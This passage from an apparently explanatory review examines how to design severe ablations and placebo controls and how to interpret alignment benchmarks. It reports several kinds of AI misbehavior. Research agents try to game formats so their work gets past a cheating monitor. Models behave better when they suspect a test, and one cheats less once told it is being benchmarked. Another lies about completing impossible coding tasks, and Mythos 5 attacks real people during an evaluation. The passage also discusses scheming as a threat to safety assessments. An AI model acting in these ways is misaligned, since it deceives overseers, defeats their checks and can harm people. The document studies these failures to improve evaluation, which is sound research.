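| It takes both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 64 | 4 | +4 |
| Their effects add up | 60 | 62 | 62 | 64 | 2 | 0 |

If either ingredient alone is enough to produce the gain, removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters. An AAR that believed this and removed both to simplify the mix would lose the whole gain. If both are needed, removing either one eliminates the whole 4-point gain, so their contributions seem to add up to 8 points.

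Adding one ingredient at a time to the old mix produces the opposite errors. Each ingredient appears to be worth 4 points if either one alone is enough to produce the gain, and nothing if the gain requires both. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes both designs and notes that even a clean ablation does not show that the components are independent.

A *two-by-two design* compares all four combinations. Its key quantity is the *interaction*:

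interaction = both − admissions only − doubts only + neither

This measures how much the effect of one ingredient changes when the other is present. It is −4 when the ingredients duplicate each other, +4 when neither works without the other, and 0 when their effects add up. Average effects can't distinguish these cases, because the effect of admissions, averaged over the cases with and without doubts, is 2 points in all three rows.

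With only two ingredients, testing every combination takes almost no extra work. Removing admissions leaves a mix with only doubts, and removing doubts leaves a mix with only admissions, so together with the full mix, the one-at-a-time ablation already covers three of the four combinations. The fourth is the old mix, which has neither ingredient and which the AAR should have trained on for just as long anyway. The AAR should compare the reduced mixes with this old mix too, not only with the full one.

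Noise is a bigger problem. If the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.8 points, because it combines four scores instead of two. An observed interaction of 4 points would then be only 1.4 standard errors from zero. Halving the standard error takes four times as many seeds and four times as many questions.

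The number of combinations also doubles with every added component. At half an hour per run and five seeds per combination, two components take 10 hours of computing and four take 40. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested only eight of the 16 combinations of its four components. The eight were chosen so that each component's average effect could be separated from interactions between pairs of components, but such a design can't tell some of those interactions apart.

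### How common interactions are

Real interactions can be larger than the ones in the table. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of four or six on-off options in small computing tasks such as classification, forecasting and document search. In 20 of its 30 datasets or records, at least one option improved the score with some settings of the other options and worsened it with others, in both cases by more than 5% of the range between the best and worst scores.

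One of their search systems ranks documents by how often words occur in them. Recording only *whether* a word occurs raised the system's quality score from 0.384 to 0.544. But when another option was reducing the weight of repeated words, the same change lowered the score from 0.629 to 0.544. Once every count is 0 or 1, there are no repeats left for that option to act on. Whether the change appears to help or hurt therefore depends on whether that option is on during the ablation.

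*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder interaction in a system that looks up documents and then answers questions. Without documents, the larger language model scored 1.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the smaller one scored 0.36. Good retrieval narrowed this gap, so how much the larger model helps depends on the quality of retrieval.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for alignment methods, but the ingredients of a training mix all act on the same model, so it would be surprising if they never interacted.

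### What makes an ablation severe

An ablation is a severe test of whether a component matters if removing a useless component would probably have shown no effect. Several things can make a useless component look important.

One is tuning. If the AAR spent two days adjusting the learning rate for the full mix and then trained the reduced mix with the same settings, some of the drop may come from settings that no longer fit. The LSTM result shows how much this can matter. The agent should therefore retune after removing the ingredient, with as many attempts as it gave the full method.

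The full and reduced mixes can also score differently by chance, so both need several new seeds. Comparing a new run of the reduced mix with the full mix's old score isn't enough, because the old score is probably inflated if the AAR picked that mix as the best of many. The new run would then tend to show a smaller gain whichever ingredient the AAR removed, and the AAR could conclude that the ingredient was vital.

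The ablated run also has to match the full run in compute and amount of data. If admissions make up a third of the mix and the agent deletes them, the model trains either on a third less text or on the remaining texts more often. Replacing the admissions with the same amount of ordinary text avoids both problems.

Before running an ablation, the agent should write down its prediction, including how much it expects performance to drop. Otherwise it can explain any result afterward. It could say that a drop shows the ingredient is important, that no drop shows the method is robust, or that a rise shows the ingredient was interfering with the others. Recording every planned ablation also helps prevent the agent from reporting only the favorable ones.

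Finally, a severe ablation often needs a *placebo condition*, a control that copies the form of an intervention without the part thought to cause the effect. The AAR could write texts with the same length, tone and first-person style as the admissions, but have the speakers report a neutral fact instead of a mistake. If the model still scores 64 with these texts, the gain didn't come from admitting mistakes. Deleting the admissions can't show this, because it removes both their form and their content.

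Lukassen and colleagues checked their analysis in a related way, by adding a component called "finalize" that returned every answer unchanged, so its true effect was zero. They correctly found no significant effect (*p* = 0.68). One correct result doesn't prove that the analysis is reliable, but a significant effect would have been a clear warning.

### A placebo test of self-repair

When a language model writes a program that fails its tests, developers often show it the error and ask it to try again. If the next attempt works, the model may have learned from the error, or it may have benefited from having another attempt or from the prompt's different layout. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tried to separate these explanations with a preregistered study of a small code model with 1.5 billion parameters.

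The study used 40 programming tasks that the model found hard. In each condition, the model had four attempts per task and succeeded if at least one passed the public tests. İşcan supplied the error information in two ways. One was the prompt, where a controller chose what to tell the model about its errors. The other was an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained on 1,964 examples of failed programs and their errors.

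| Method | Condition | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Real errors, with a controller that keeps learning | 10 |
| Prompt | Placebo: same layout, error content removed | 12 |
| Prompt | Errors from a different task | 8 |
| Prompt | Baseline: the controller without further learning | 7 |
| Adapter | Trained on real errors | 8 |
| Adapter | Placebo: trained on errors assigned to the wrong tasks | 10 |
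| Adapter | Baseline: no adapter | 8 |

İşcan decided in advance that the real errors had to beat both the baseline and every placebo. The required margins for prompts were three tasks over the baseline and five over each placebo, and for adapters they were four tasks in both comparisons. İşcan justifies the rule with Mayo and Spanos's account of severity, since the form of the retry is the most plausible rival explanation for any improvement.

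Including the real errors in the prompt narrowly passed the first comparison, 10 to 7. Without the placebos, the study would have met its own target, and the gain might have been credited to the error content. But the placebo with no error content did even better. The adapter trained on real errors failed both comparisons.

İşcan acknowledges that this doesn't show error content is useless. The paired test of the prompt against its baseline depends only on tasks where one condition succeeded and the other failed. There were seven, and the real errors did better on five (*p* = 0.23). Even six would have given a *p*-value just above 0.05. The two trained adapters differed on only four tasks, and the real errors did better on one. If real errors did better on two-thirds of such tasks in the long run, a result this bad or worse would still happen about 11% of the time. The study is therefore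 a weak test of the claim that error content makes no difference, but it does show that the simple comparison with a baseline was not enough to attribute the gain to error content.

The study also shows how easy it is to build a placebo that removes too much, which makes the test easier to pass. In a pilot, the placebo prompt left out the programming task as well as the error content, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it. İşcan noticed, restored the task and recorded the change.

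İşcan also checked that the adapter had loaded properly, because a failed load would have produced the same tie with the baseline. Switching the adapter on changed the model's output, and switching it off restored the original output exactly. An AAR should run a similar check whenever an ablation shows no effect, for instance by confirming that the admissions are missing from the training file.

Unequal budgets can also create an apparent gain. Earlier in the same research programme, a method for dividing attempts among different settings seemed to gain 6 percentage points, but the gain disappeared once İşcan matched the number of attempts. Even the final study matched only the number of outputs, not prompt length or computation. It also covers only one small model and tasks chosen for their difficulty, so larger models may make better use of their errors.

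### Can language models plan ablations?

Abramovich and Chechik built AblationBench to measure how well language models plan ablations. It has two tasks:

- In the author task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. The answer key consists of 230 ablations that the authors of 83 papers actually reported.
- In the reviewer task, a model reads a full conference submission and proposes two missing ablations. The answer key comes from the reviews of 350 ICLR submissions.

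A proposal counts as correct if it matches an ablation in the key. On the author task, it has to target the same part of the method and change it in a similar way. Three language models judge each match by majority vote. The order is shuffled, and the judges aren't told which list came from the paper. Abramovich and Chechik compared these judges with human labels on 123 plans and found moderate agreement, 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

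The best planner, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations in the key, averaged over the two tasks, and 33% of its proposals were correct. Giving it tools and letting it work in several steps did not help. The models were better at suggesting components to remove than at suggesting sensible replacements. The replacements they proposed were often just different hyperparameters.

Ten PhD students also tried the author task, on one paper each. Their F1 score, which combines the share of the key they found with the share of their proposals that were correct, was 0.66, against 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Much of the difference came from precision, as the students were more selective while models tended to fill all the available slots. Ten papers is a small sample, and the students could choose from 15, so they may have picked topics they knew. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

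But a high score would not mean that a model can plan a severe test, because predicting what authors did is a different skill from finding the experiment most likely to prove them wrong. Authors choose their ablations partly to persuade reviewers that every component is worth having, and they can leave out the ones that went badly. If they never ran a placebo condition, a model that proposes one gets no credit.

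Abramovich and Chechik acknowledge that the key may omit valid ablations. When they checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals, 58 matched the key and only seven of the others were valuable additions, so omissions from the key mostly don't explain the low scores. The reviewer task is closer to what an AAR needs because reviewers look for gaps, but they don't always ask for the experiment that most threatens a paper's claim. A more direct benchmark would plant a useless component in a method and test whether the model's ablations expose it.

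### Agents that run ablations

Several systems now both plan and run ablations. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a language model proposes ablations of a method the system has just improved, and a coding agent writes and runs the experiments.

In *AblateCell*, Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that first reproduces a published result and then removes components one at a time. They tested it on three programs that predict how cells respond to genetic changes. It completed 88.9% of the work without human help, compared with 59.0% for six human experts, who had two hours per task and at most five debugging attempts per experiment. It also identified 93.3% of the components that experts agreed were the five most important in each program.

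This is good evidence that agents can do the practical work. But Xia and colleagues define a component's importance as the change in performance when only that component is removed from the full model. Under that definition, two components that duplicate each other both count as unimportant. An agent that uses the definition will miss both components, and its answer will match an answer key built on the same definition.

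How much a step matters also depends on the measure. In one of the three programs, disabling a key step raised the mean squared error by 89.7% but lowered the correlation between predicted and true values by only 0.012.

Ning and colleagues tested whether agents understand what their experiments show. In tasks with four options, an agent saw the results for two of the 16 combinations, could test eight more, and had to predict the rest. In 18 attempts, DeepSeek's Flash model picked the best combination seven times, but it estimated every option's effect to within 10% of the score range only once. A standard statistical method found the best combination in 15 of 22 tasks, but in 13 of those 15 it got at least one effect wrong by more than 10% of the range. An agent can evidently find a good method without knowing which parts make it good.

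Flash did better in a later experiment, where the agents submitted their predictions in a different format. Ning and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that no option has any effect and 1 is perfect. Flash averaged 0.82 across 12 tasks, while a statistical model given the same measurements averaged 0.67. Unlike the statistical model, Flash could read the program's code, which sometimes shows that one option switches another off.

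*DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that accounts for dependencies between changes. For each planned change, the agent records the reason, the expected effect, the other changes it depends on, and the result that would count as a pass. It then arranges the changes in a graph. For example, one change might create a new data representation that another uses to improve training. The representation may not affect the score by itself, so the agent checks only whether it has the intended property. It then tests the training change by comparing the two changes combined against the representation alone. The agent tests several changes together when they work only as a group.

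The full system averaged 0.537 across six programming and optimization tasks. A version that tested each change separately, without the others it depended on, averaged 0.500, and one that used only the final score of the complete method averaged 0.491. With only two runs per version on each task, the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but it is encouraging that the full system scored highest on all six tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test every combination of their system's features, so their results don't show how those features interact.

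DAGLoop nearly meets the conditions for a severe ablation, since the agent must commit to a prediction before each test. But when a valid test fails, the agent may revise the method or the *expected effect* and try again. That makes sense for improving a program, but a pass on the fourth version of a prediction is much weaker evidence for an explanation than a pass on the first. DAGLoop records the failed tests and earlier versions, so a reader can check how many attempts a prediction took.

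## From a measured effect to a claim about alignment

Suppose the AAR has retrained the old and new data mixes with fresh seeds, scored them on fresh questions, and used a placebo to show that the gain depends on speakers admitting mistakes. If the gain is still 4 points and the standard error has shrunk to 0.5, the severity of the claim "the score rose" is practically 1.

None of this work tests whether the model is more honest. Evasion is one *rival explanation*, meaning another account of the same result under which the claim is false. The model may also have learned what a good answer on this benchmark looks like, or it may recognise when it is being tested and behave better then. Each could produce the gain the AAR observed.

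### Experiments that separate the rivals

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the invented honesty benchmark, if it is the whole explanation.

| Experiment | More honest | Learned the format | Recognises tests | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | Gain of 4 | Gain of 4 | Gain of 4 | Gain of 4 |
| Same facts and pressure, new format | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain remains if it still looks like a test | Gain remains |
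| Press statement for an innocent company | True statement | False admission | True statement | Vague statement |
| Same format, signs of a test removed | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | Gain remains |
| Harmless questions, no pressure | Answers as before | Answers as before | Answers as before | Answers fewer |

Many of the benchmark's questions ask for a press statement about something awkward. The AAR's training texts are full of people admitting mistakes, so the model may only have learned to write an admission whenever someone asks for a statement. One check is to move the same facts and pressure into a sales chat, or into a reply at the end of a long email thread. A stricter check is to keep the press statement but make the company innocent, because a model that has only learned the format will admit to a mistake nobody made.

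AARs tried to exploit formats in ten of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating. One agent planned to describe its exercises as "genuinely generic" to get past the monitor. None of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard, which is reassuring. But a model can also pick up a format from data that nobody designed for that purpose, and a monitor that looks for cheating may not detect this.

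Caution is the easiest rival explanation to check. The AAR can count how many answers given under pressure state a belief, and it can also ask harmless questions that the original model answered readily. With 1,200 such questions, a drop from 95% answered to 90% would be more than four standard errors.

The explanations can also each be partly true. Two of the 4 points might come from honesty and the other two from caution, so the AAR should estimate how much of the gain remains in each experiment instead of picking one explanation.

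### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures it in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Researchers count how often a model mentions a possible test in its reasoning or answers, and ask it directly to distinguish tests from real use. Some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't give to models yet. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

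The newest models often suspect that they are being tested. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

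Suspicion matters for the honesty claim only if it changes what the model does. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that it can. The task was a honeypot, a situation that deliberately offers a chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

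Fable 5.2's cheating rate was also about zero in almost every environment of peralice's wider benchmark, and peralice briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But the model cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program. In peralice's tentative view, it lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, even though Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often on the benchmark.

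The added line mentions behavior as well as a benchmark, so it does not cleanly test recognition. It may have worked as a reminder to behave, and a newer model may be better at following such reminders. Two placebo lines would help, one that mentions a speed benchmark and one that asks for good behavior without mentioning a benchmark.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change the measured effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments on a model that puts a marker in its output when it takes a situation for a test. When the prompt stated that the situation was not an evaluation, the marker almost disappeared. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because deployed models can also be evaluated. An AAR that tried only the second wording could wrongly conclude that its model does not respond to signs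 of a test.

Other evidence points to smaller effects. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had "shown only modest behavioral effects". Anthropic also tried suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's internal representations of a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, the model then cooperated more with misuse, while deception and power seeking hardly changed. So test recognition may inflate safety scores much more for some failures than for others.

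Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this figure does not show how much the behavior changed or in which direction. The objection is fair, since correcting an audit score requires both.

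The AAR can measure the effect on its own result. It would use another two-by-two design, running the honesty benchmark before and after training, with and without signs of a test, and comparing the two gains. With a standard error of 0.5 points on each gain, the AAR would almost certainly detect the complete loss of a 4-point gain.

A very small model may be too weak to recognize tests, but training can change a model's ability to recognize them along with the behavior it targets. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic seemed to get better at detecting signs of a test. A data mix that makes a model more eager to meet expectations could therefore raise both its honesty score and its evaluation awareness.

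In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness or refusals of harmless requests, which helps guard against two of the three rival explanations. In one of these experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% for alignment on automated audits, compared with 72% for the released model. Nobody used the audits to choose a method in the study's main experiments, but here the agent had spent about 60 hours trying to raise the audit score, so the 65% is weaker evidence than a score on a test it had not been trying to improve on.

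A model's good behavior in a test it recognizes is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, but bad behavior in such a test is still informative. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

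*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes the limit. If anything about a test correlates with its being a test, a model's behavior can depend on that clue, and then no finite set of behavioral tests can identify what the model does elsewhere. This holds whether the model is strategic or has merely overfitted to the test's regularities, because the evaluation can't distinguish the two. The result limits what tests can prove but doesn't show that such behavior is likely, and an experiment that removes the clue can still make it much less plausible.

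### Why Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, see the gap between score and claim as a general danger for automated alignment research. They imagine a program in which each generation of agents helps people decide whether the next is safe to deploy. The program ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next agent is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Even if no current agent is scheming, they argue, the assessment could go badly wrong:

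1. Nobody can directly measure the alignment of a very capable system, because that would mean letting it act where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use proxies and judge how much each one reveals about alignment.
2. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Reviewers will miss some errors, and agents that learn from human feedback will repeat them.
3. Most sciences correct their errors through repeated attempts. Alignment research can't rely on this, because an optimistic mistake could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices.
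4. Automated research could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically misleading.

The first premise is clearly true of scheming in future systems, but less clearly true of everyday failures such as sycophancy, since a company can compare a benchmark with real conversations. Bowkis and colleagues contrast alignment with capabilities, which they consider generally easy to measure. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the review by Bean and colleagues found no evidence of validity for almost half of the language-model benchmarks it covered. Still, customers soon notice if a model with a high coding score can't code, while they might get no such warning if a model is scheming.

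The evidence for the second premise is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon it. The example shows that experts can share an error for decades, but not how often researchers misjudge alignment proxies. Bowkis and colleagues list errors by current agents, such as GPT-5.5 lying about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but people caught those errors. A good experiment also helped to correct the physicists' mistaken judgement about the aether.

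They do give reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find than humans' errors. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

The third premise is strong for a disaster that nobody can undo, but most errors in alignment research can be undone. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can reliably test their methods on today's weaker models, where the risk is low. They question whether these methods will keep working beyond human level. Evaluation awareness is a concrete reason to share that doubt. A proxy that worked on one model may stop working on a successor that recognises the test, and the score alone would not reveal the change.

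Even a real incident may not settle how to interpret a proxy. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or evaluation awareness.

Chen and colleagues respond to this argument by choosing failures that benchmarks measure. They use evaluations specified in advance to determine whether a fix works, so the outcome depends less on open-ended human judgement. They also require improvement across several benchmarks with different framings. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks add an adversarial string of text to harmful requests, place them in a role-play or reword them. The winning methods also did well on held-out benchmarks and in behavioral audits, which makes it hard to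 attribute the gains to one benchmark's format.

The people who chose the benchmarks still had to judge what those benchmarks mean. But it is better to make that judgement once, before the results are in and where others can examine it, than to repeat it for each of 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for behavior in deployment. They have not tested whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they point out that an AAR has no benchmark to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have one.

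The two positions are compatible. The August 2026 study is good evidence that AARs can reduce known, measurable failures, but very weak evidence that AARs could show that a more capable successor is not scheming, which is the claim Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

### Five tests that share a flaw

Bowkis and colleagues warn that using several imperfect proxies instead of one helps much less if the proxies can fail together. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how agents behave and that theory is wrong, the probability of scheming is much higher than ten independent papers would suggest.

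Suppose a model passes each of five honesty tests 80% of the time if it is honest and 20% of the time if it isn't. One pass multiplies the odds that it is honest by 80/20, or 4. If the tests are independent, five passes multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024. A reader who started at 50% would then be 99.9% sure that the model is honest.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes the model pass all five regardless. For example, every test might count evasion as honesty.

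P(five passes, if honest) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.395

P(five passes, if not honest) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.100

The ratio drops to about 3.9, so the five tests together are worth slightly less than one good test. The reader who started at 50% should be only about 80% sure. More tests of the same kind don't help:

| Tests passed, out of the same number | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
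|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 29 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 10 | About 1 million | 12 | 2.0 |

If the tests may share a flaw, the ratio eventually falls as passes accumulate. Even an honest model would pass ten sound tests in a row only 11% of the time, so a perfect record starts to suggest that the tests are broken. Under these assumptions, four passes and one failure are better evidence of honesty than five passes, because the failure rules out the flaw and the ratio is then 64.

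The 10% is an assumption, and real flaws rarely affect every test completely. But the calculation indicates that effort should go into reducing the chance of a shared flaw rather than adding tests. Reducing that chance from 10% to 1% raises the value of five passes from 3.9 to 32, whereas doubling the number of tests roughly halves that value. Researchers can look for the flaw by running all five tests on a model they have deliberately trained to evade. If that model passes them all, the tests can't support the honesty claim.

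AARs make shared flaws more likely because copies of one language model have the same weights and training. Human reviewers also share biases, and papers often rely on the same methods. Some of these connections are easy to spot, but others may be unknown. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent select a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out. The safety assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

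### An agent that explains parts of a network

Explaining a model's internals involves the same gap between measurement and claim as judging the model by its answers. Researchers can measure what happens when they change a component, but they have to infer what the component does.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes such inferences. It studies *circuits*, small sets of components inside a language model that carry out a particular task. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. In the best-known task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

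The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and it examines the components one at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments. It can check which words a head attends to, see what the model would predict from its internal state halfway through, or replace a component's output with the output from a different prompt. The agent used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

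Haklay and colleagues compared the results with human explanations for six published tasks:

- Identifying the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary, in GPT-2 Small
- The same task in another small model, Pythia-160M
- Choosing a number greater than an earlier one
- Completing acronyms
- Naming the colors of objects
- Tracking which box contains which object

GPT-5 judged whether each of the agent's explanations matched a published one, and if so, which. The agent usually did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one pass, with no chance to test a hypothesis. Because the two scored about the same, the score is a poor measure of whether an agent does careful research.

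The published explanations weren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token (a word or part of a word) in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the published explanation would lose points for what may have been the better answer.

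Memory was another problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary task, it listed the components and their functions without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. For other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible explanation. None of this was obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, usually avoided the published terms and still made mistakes.

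Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence at all by mixing the experimental results for the Mary task with randomly shuffled versions. With more than 70% noise, accuracy fell substantially, so memory can't fully explain the agent's performance. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may have recovered the pattern despite the noise, or it may have relied on what it remembered, and either could produce this result.

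They propose a different test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should have little effect on the model's predictions. They swap the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, then separately the weights that determine what information it passes on. They average the resulting changes to get a distance between the two heads. A standard clustering measure, which runs from −1 to 1, then shows whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups.

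| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-pass system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Object tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are clearly better than random ones, so it found some real structure. They are usually worse than the published groups, and no better overall than those of the one-pass system. The agent could have failed the swap test in a way that it could not have failed matching by a judge, because the network's behavior determines the swap test's result.

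But the measure tests only the grouping. An agent could group the right heads together and still misdescribe what they do. An agent that had memorised the published groups would also score well, so the test is most useful for circuits that nobody has described yet. Haklay and colleagues, who present the measure as a proof of concept, suggest using it to choose among several runs, which would inflate the winning score for the reasons given earlier.

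### Controls with random networks

Another control is to test whether an interpretability method gives equally good results on a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tried this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. A language model writes an explanation of each feature, and the explanation scores highly if it helps predict where the feature is active.

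Heap and colleagues applied the method to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models got similar scores. The gap was wider for the smaller models. When the researchers fed random noise into a trained model, the scores were close to chance, so the method didn't give high scores to everything.

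A likely reason is that ordinary text already has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves some of it. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to explain, even in an untrained network. Trained and random models did differ in the range of words that activated features in later layers. These features responded to a wider range of words in trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few in random models. So the trained networks had learned something that the usual score didn't detect.

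In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly randomised autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could explain the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though the designs accounted for 71% of the variation.

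The comparison shows that these measures are not a severe test of whether an autoencoder has found the features that a model uses. It doesn't show that sparse autoencoders learn nothing, because the restricted versions could still train their other parts, and in one version the random directions could move by up to about 37 degrees.

These controls support Bowkis and colleagues' premise about flawed judgement, because they show that researchers had treated the scores as evidence of something the scores don't establish. But other researchers found the problem before it caused a disaster, using an experiment that took fairly few resources. Where a control like this exists, iteration can correct a misleading proxy safely.

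An AAR could use the same control if it claimed to have found an "honesty feature" that its data mix strengthened. It should repeat the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights, and on a model trained for just as long on the old mix. If the search finds an equally convincing honesty feature in the random copy, finding one in the trained model is no evidence that the model learned to be honest.

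## How often agents test their own hypotheses

An AAR could quickly repeat its search on a random network, and many of the other checks described so far take just as little work, but agents may not run them unless told to. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, reports that these systems now routinely calculate *p*-values but mostly omit power analysis, preregistration and a full list of the tests they tried. Someone has to read the traces to find out what agents do during a run.

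### Turning traces into graphs

The largest study of agents' habits comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They carried out more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. In four of these, the agent mainly has to follow a known procedure:

- simulating molecules
- placing a molecule on a crystal surface
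- training a program to predict the properties of materials
- operating an atomic force microscope

Three others require investigation. The agent has to identify a molecule from its spectra, find out which ions are in a solution, or reconstruct a hidden network of resistors from measurements. The eighth domain, planning a chemical synthesis, falls in between.

The researchers used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) and two scaffolds, which are programs that send a model prompts and run its tool calls. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, while in the second it calls tools through a structured interface.

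To study the reasoning itself, they turned 626 ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces in two passes. It first marked hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgments and commitments to an answer, supporting each label with a quotation. It then drew arrows between them, for example from a hypothesis to a test of it, from a test to the evidence it produced, and from an old hypothesis to its revised version.

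The researchers then searched the graphs for fixed patterns. They counted a hypothesis with no arrow to a test as an untested claim, and evidence that leads to nothing later in the trace as ignored evidence. The table shows how many traces contained each pattern.

| Pattern in the trace | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
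| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No revision of any hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In the detective domains, where testing matters most, untested claims were more common, at 63%.

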